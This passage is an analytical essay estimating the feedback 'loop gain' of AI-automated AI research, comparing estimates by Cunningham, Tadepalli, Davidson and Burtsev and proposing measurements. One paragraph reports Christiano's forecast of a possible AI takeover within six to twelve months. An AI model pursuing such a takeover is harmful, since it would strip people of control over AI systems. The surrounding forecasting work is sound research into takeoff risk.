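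Some of Christiano's other predictions from the exchange have held up better than his trillion-dollar one. He expected AI that automates AI research to do recognisable programming and machine-learning work, with a lot of trial and error and close human oversight. He thought the most capable systems would come from large laboratories spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. He also expected that people could measure the pace of AI research from standard benchmarks, as METR has now tried to do.

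Large revenues, agents that write most of the code and a year of progress at twice the old rate are what one would expect on Christiano's view, but they don't rule out Soares's, because a sudden jump in general ability could still come later. Google DeepMind's steady index also fits both views, since some companies may benefit sooner than others and rising difficulty can cancel a moderate amount of feedback.

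The acceleration at Anthropic was harder to see from outside than Christiano's argument might suggest. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People who follow AI professionally were surprised by a change that had been under way for a year, because the clearest data came from models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz rightly objects that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same in public for some time, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether those statements were based on measurements or were marketing.

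*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano expected very little more warning and called for a pause. He predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if progress that fast also made output double within a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by the definition Christiano proposed in 2018.

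## Estimates of the loop gain

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but the same rate of progress can come from strong feedback or from fast-growing outside inputs. Estimating the loop gain requires knowing how much each improvement adds to research and how much further improvement the extra research brings. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the gain from published figures in September 2026 and concluded that the loop was below the threshold but probably getting stronger. Other recent estimates are near or above one, partly because they describe a later stage of automation or a larger loop.

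### From a fourfold uplift to a loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues trace a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency through the feedback loop. The gain makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the added effort raises efficiency again. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three responses is greater than one.

The last response, from effort back to efficiency, is the return to research. The paper estimates it at 1 (ln 3 / ln 3) because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Effort is an average of laboratory staff and computing power for experiments, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the weights, but they hardly matter when staff and computing power grow equally fast.

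The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the 4.5-point rise in ECI associated with each doubling of compute. This is about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which the authors found almost no evidence. They therefore calculated how large it would have to be. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, each ECI point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. (This is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to about 17% in ordinary percentages.)

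They then spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points that Claude models gained from February 2025 to Opus 4.8, which gives an uplift of about 9% per point, well short of the threshold.

The paper does not calculate the loop gain, but extending its arithmetic gives a value of about 0.56 ((ln 4 / 16) × 6.5), which implies a feedback multiplier of about 2.3.

### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

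The fourfold figure is based on people's estimates of their own productivity and covers only human work. If labour accounts for half of research costs, a fourfold increase in labour doubles research effort, and the loop gain falls to 0.28. If labour accounts for a third, the loop gain is 0.19 and the multiplier is only 1.2.

Some of the uplift came from staff learning to use coding agents and laboratories running many more of them, rather than from better models. A better model alone would not produce that part of the increase again, so it does not belong in the loop gain.

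The survey and the scores may also refer to different models. The survey figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point increase is measured up to Opus 4.8. The estimated loop gain would be 0.47 instead of 0.56 if the model staff were judging scored three points higher than Opus 4.8, and 0.69 if it scored three points lower.

### What the average can hide

An average over 16 points may be too low for the present even if it is accurate for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research to capability is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

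In autumn 2025, Anthropic's staff still estimated their uplift at about 1.25. If models had gained eight of the 16 points by then, the loop gain was 0.18 over the first eight points and 0.95 over the last eight, though the average is still 0.56. If they had gained ten, the loop gain over the last six was 1.26, which is above the threshold. Both splits are hypothetical, because nobody has published uplift and ECI scores model by model. Taken at face value, then, the survey answers are consistent with a loop gain either below or above the threshold by spring 2026.

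Later reports suggest a weaker loop. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their uplift from the latest internal models at about twelve, three times the March figure. At METR's estimate of 29 points a year, the company's models gained about 17 points between March and October. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale as the ECI, the loop gain over those months was about 0.42. Uplift could therefore have tripled without the loop getting stronger. The calculation is no more reliable than the informal reports, but it is a good reason not to treat rising uplift as proof of a rising gain.

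### How uncertain each response is

Researchers disagree most widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. For estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the table shows the return to research and the loop gain that each implies, with their other figures and the fourfold uplift unchanged. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

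| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small runs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest runs | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.10 | 1.18 |

With tenfold growth, the loop would already be supercritical. Both estimates for all stages of training are of the same quantity, so the gap between them reflects ignorance about recent models. Outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024.

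The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Total headcount is a poor guide to the number of researchers, and if effort only doubled each year, the return would be 1.6 and the loop gain 0.89. Counting computing power for AI researchers would have the opposite effect. At OpenAI, this computing power grew a hundredfold in six months. If that growth continued for a year, and the computing power made up even a tenth of research spending, the growth rate of effort would rise by about three quarters. The paper reasonably leaves this increase out because its efficiency figure dates from before coding agents became common.

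Past returns may also be a poor guide to research by millions of AI agents, because they come from far smaller numbers of human researchers. If Trammell is right about the limits of dividing up research, much larger groups would get less from each additional member.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort to capability without asking staff. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the percentage increase in copies of a model that would be worth as much as one more ECI point. Work from 2023 by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson implies that this increase is about 15 to 30%. For the loop to reach the threshold, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers if the figure is 30%, or all of it if the figure is 15%. If it spent 10%, the loop gain would be 0.1 to 0.2.

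That is far below 0.56, and staff overestimating their uplift could explain much of the difference. But the spending method also has serious problems. Its estimate of a point's value combines two studies of different tasks and older models. It also assumes that laboratories spend on AI labour in proportion to its present value, but a company that has just raised its use of coding models a hundredfold is probably still adjusting.

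The 6.5-point response is the best measured of the three, but it would be lower for a laboratory with fixed compute if many algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs.

Given the evidence about uplift, the present loop gain is probably below 0.56. The main reason to doubt this is that efficiency may have been growing much faster than threefold a year.

### Where the gain is heading

In Tadepalli's model, as AI takes over more of research, the loop gain tends towards the smaller of two returns, one for AI's efficiency on the tasks it can do and one for its capability, meaning the range of tasks it can do.

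Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives a return of 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, adjusted for cheaper hardware, which implies efficiency growth of 1.17 a year. The other half goes to three studies of training, which give 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. Using only the cost figure would give a return of 1.36, and using only the lowest training figure would give about 0.1.

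To estimate the capability returns, he combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks that METR uses to measure it. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and estimates that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. His estimate of the returns is 3.45, well above one. But the 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and real research contains projects that last months.

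To see how much such weaknesses matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the model's six inputs from the ranges he considered plausible.

| | Best estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

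In 49% of the draws, both returns exceed one and progress runs away. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80% of the draws.

Even the best estimate of the efficiency returns, 1.07, depends on what counts as research effort. If effort includes computing power for experiments, it has grown at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the estimate falls to 0.80. The model would also count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task, which leaves out one possible source of much faster progress.

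A loop gain of 0.56 today is consistent with an eventual gain of 1.07. In Tadepalli's model, while AI labour is still scarce, the loop gain equals the efficiency returns multiplied by AI's share of research labour. With returns of 1.07, the loop gain is 0.54 when AI supplies half the labour and 0.96 when it supplies nine tenths.

The gain can also overshoot. With 90% of tasks automated and 100 researcher-equivalents of AI for every person, his equations and best estimates give a current gain of about 1.6, because each further improvement still removes a good deal of the human bottleneck. Afterwards the gain would sink towards 1.07. A loop that will end up just below the threshold could therefore spend some time above it first. (These values follow from his equations, but he does not report them.)

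Estimates from 2025 assumed that AI already did all the research, in which case the loop gain equals the return to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for scarce computing power for experiments, as Davidson and colleagues reported that March. Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4, apparently before that allowance. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

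These figures are based on the history of particular kinds of software. The return was about 1.4 for training image-recognition models, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints. On this evidence, Davidson and colleagues gave roughly even odds that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration once AI had automated the research.

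The central estimates have changed little since. Cunningham and his coauthors use a return of 1, and Tadepalli puts efficiency returns at 1.07. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the estimates all divide one historical growth rate by another and several use the same studies. An error in the record of algorithmic progress would affect most of them at once.

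### Drawing a larger loop

Estimates can also differ because they include different things in the loop. The figure of 0.56 combines one company's uplift with efficiency gains from the whole field. Suppose three equally productive laboratories use all of one another's discoveries and have a joint loop gain of 0.56. Measuring one laboratory in isolation would give a gain of only 0.19, because two thirds of the feedback comes through its rivals' discoveries.

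Effects between laboratories can determine whether progress runs away, because laboratories that are each subcritical can be supercritical together. In Burtsev's model, the joint loop gain is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects. It is the factor by which one pass through the network multiplies the fastest-growing combination of improvements.

Burtsev compares three hypothetical networks. In the first, closed laboratories improve mainly through their own work, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, an open ecosystem, each laboratory is below the threshold on its own but learns much from the others. In the third, competing blocs are also below the threshold on their own but have a joint gain of about 1.15. Research effort is measured relative to a common baseline, and time is measured in years.

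| Network | Research effort | Generation time | Time to AGI | AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The open ecosystem puts in the least effort but goes from AGI to superintelligence fastest. Burtsev chose all the inputs to illustrate how networks behave, so the dates mean little, but the general point is sound. Laboratories that publish less may weaken the field's loop without weakening their own, and no measurement inside one company can rule out that the field as a whole is supercritical.

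The three-part calculation also leaves out improvements that reduce the compute needed to run models, which let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this as a second loop that could push a subcritical loop over the threshold. They think it is currently weak, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment soon ran out of improvements no matter how much METR spent on the agents.

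Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which creates another loop. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their condition but do not estimate it. Under their assumptions, it would reach the threshold by itself only if a laboratory's budget grew by about 15% for each ECI point.

AI companies' revenue has been growing roughly threefold a year. If scores rose by 15 points a year, Anthropic's rate before its recent acceleration, and better models caused all the revenue growth, compute budgets that kept pace with revenue would rise by about 7% for each point. The loop gain from buying training compute would then be about 0.48, which would bring the total from 0.56 to 1.04, just past the threshold. If better models caused only half the revenue growth, the total would be 0.80 and the multiplier would be five.

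This calculation also extends the paper's, and it probably overstates feedback because it assumes that extra money turns into extra compute one for one. Chips may be scarce, and local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The economic loop is also slow, since customers have to adopt a model and builders have to finish data centres before the revenue adds computing power. Even so, a subcritical loop inside the laboratories doesn't show that the AI industry as a whole is subcritical.

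Davidson and colleagues work out the general case in their 2026 paper on innovation networks. Research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and the output of the whole economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so even the 5% automation outside software can matter in their simulation of a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

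In an earlier paper, from 2025, Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated a 50% chance that progress would accelerate through software alone, 75% if AI also improved chip designs, and 90% if AI and robots built the chips too. These are personal judgements about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The larger loops are more likely to be supercritical, but they would run more slowly because they depend on factories and construction.

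### Measurements that would narrow the range

Better data on efficiency would help most in predicting whether the loop will lead to an explosion. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Laboratories could narrow the range of plausible rates by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, and how much it now takes to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

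The present loop gain depends more on how research effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want randomised trials to measure the benefit of extra capability. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others a model that scores five ECI points lower. If productivity rises by 9% a point, the teams with the newer model would be about 1.5 times as productive. If it rises by 17% a point, the response that research as a whole would need to reach the threshold, they would be about 2.2 times as productive. With models only one point apart, the productivity gains would be 9% and 17%, which would be much harder to distinguish.

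Converting the result into research effort would also require the laboratory to disclose how it divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. As an inexpensive check on how far these inputs can replace one another, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A stronger test would randomly vary the labour and computing power given to teams of AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know what share of a laboratory's technical advances AI produces.

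Burtsev identifies two more missing measurements for the field as a whole: how much of the potential gain from AI research survives testing and reaches the next model, and how much one laboratory's improvements help the others. Laboratories would have to repeat all these measurements with each generation of models, because a single estimate cannot show whether the gain is rising.
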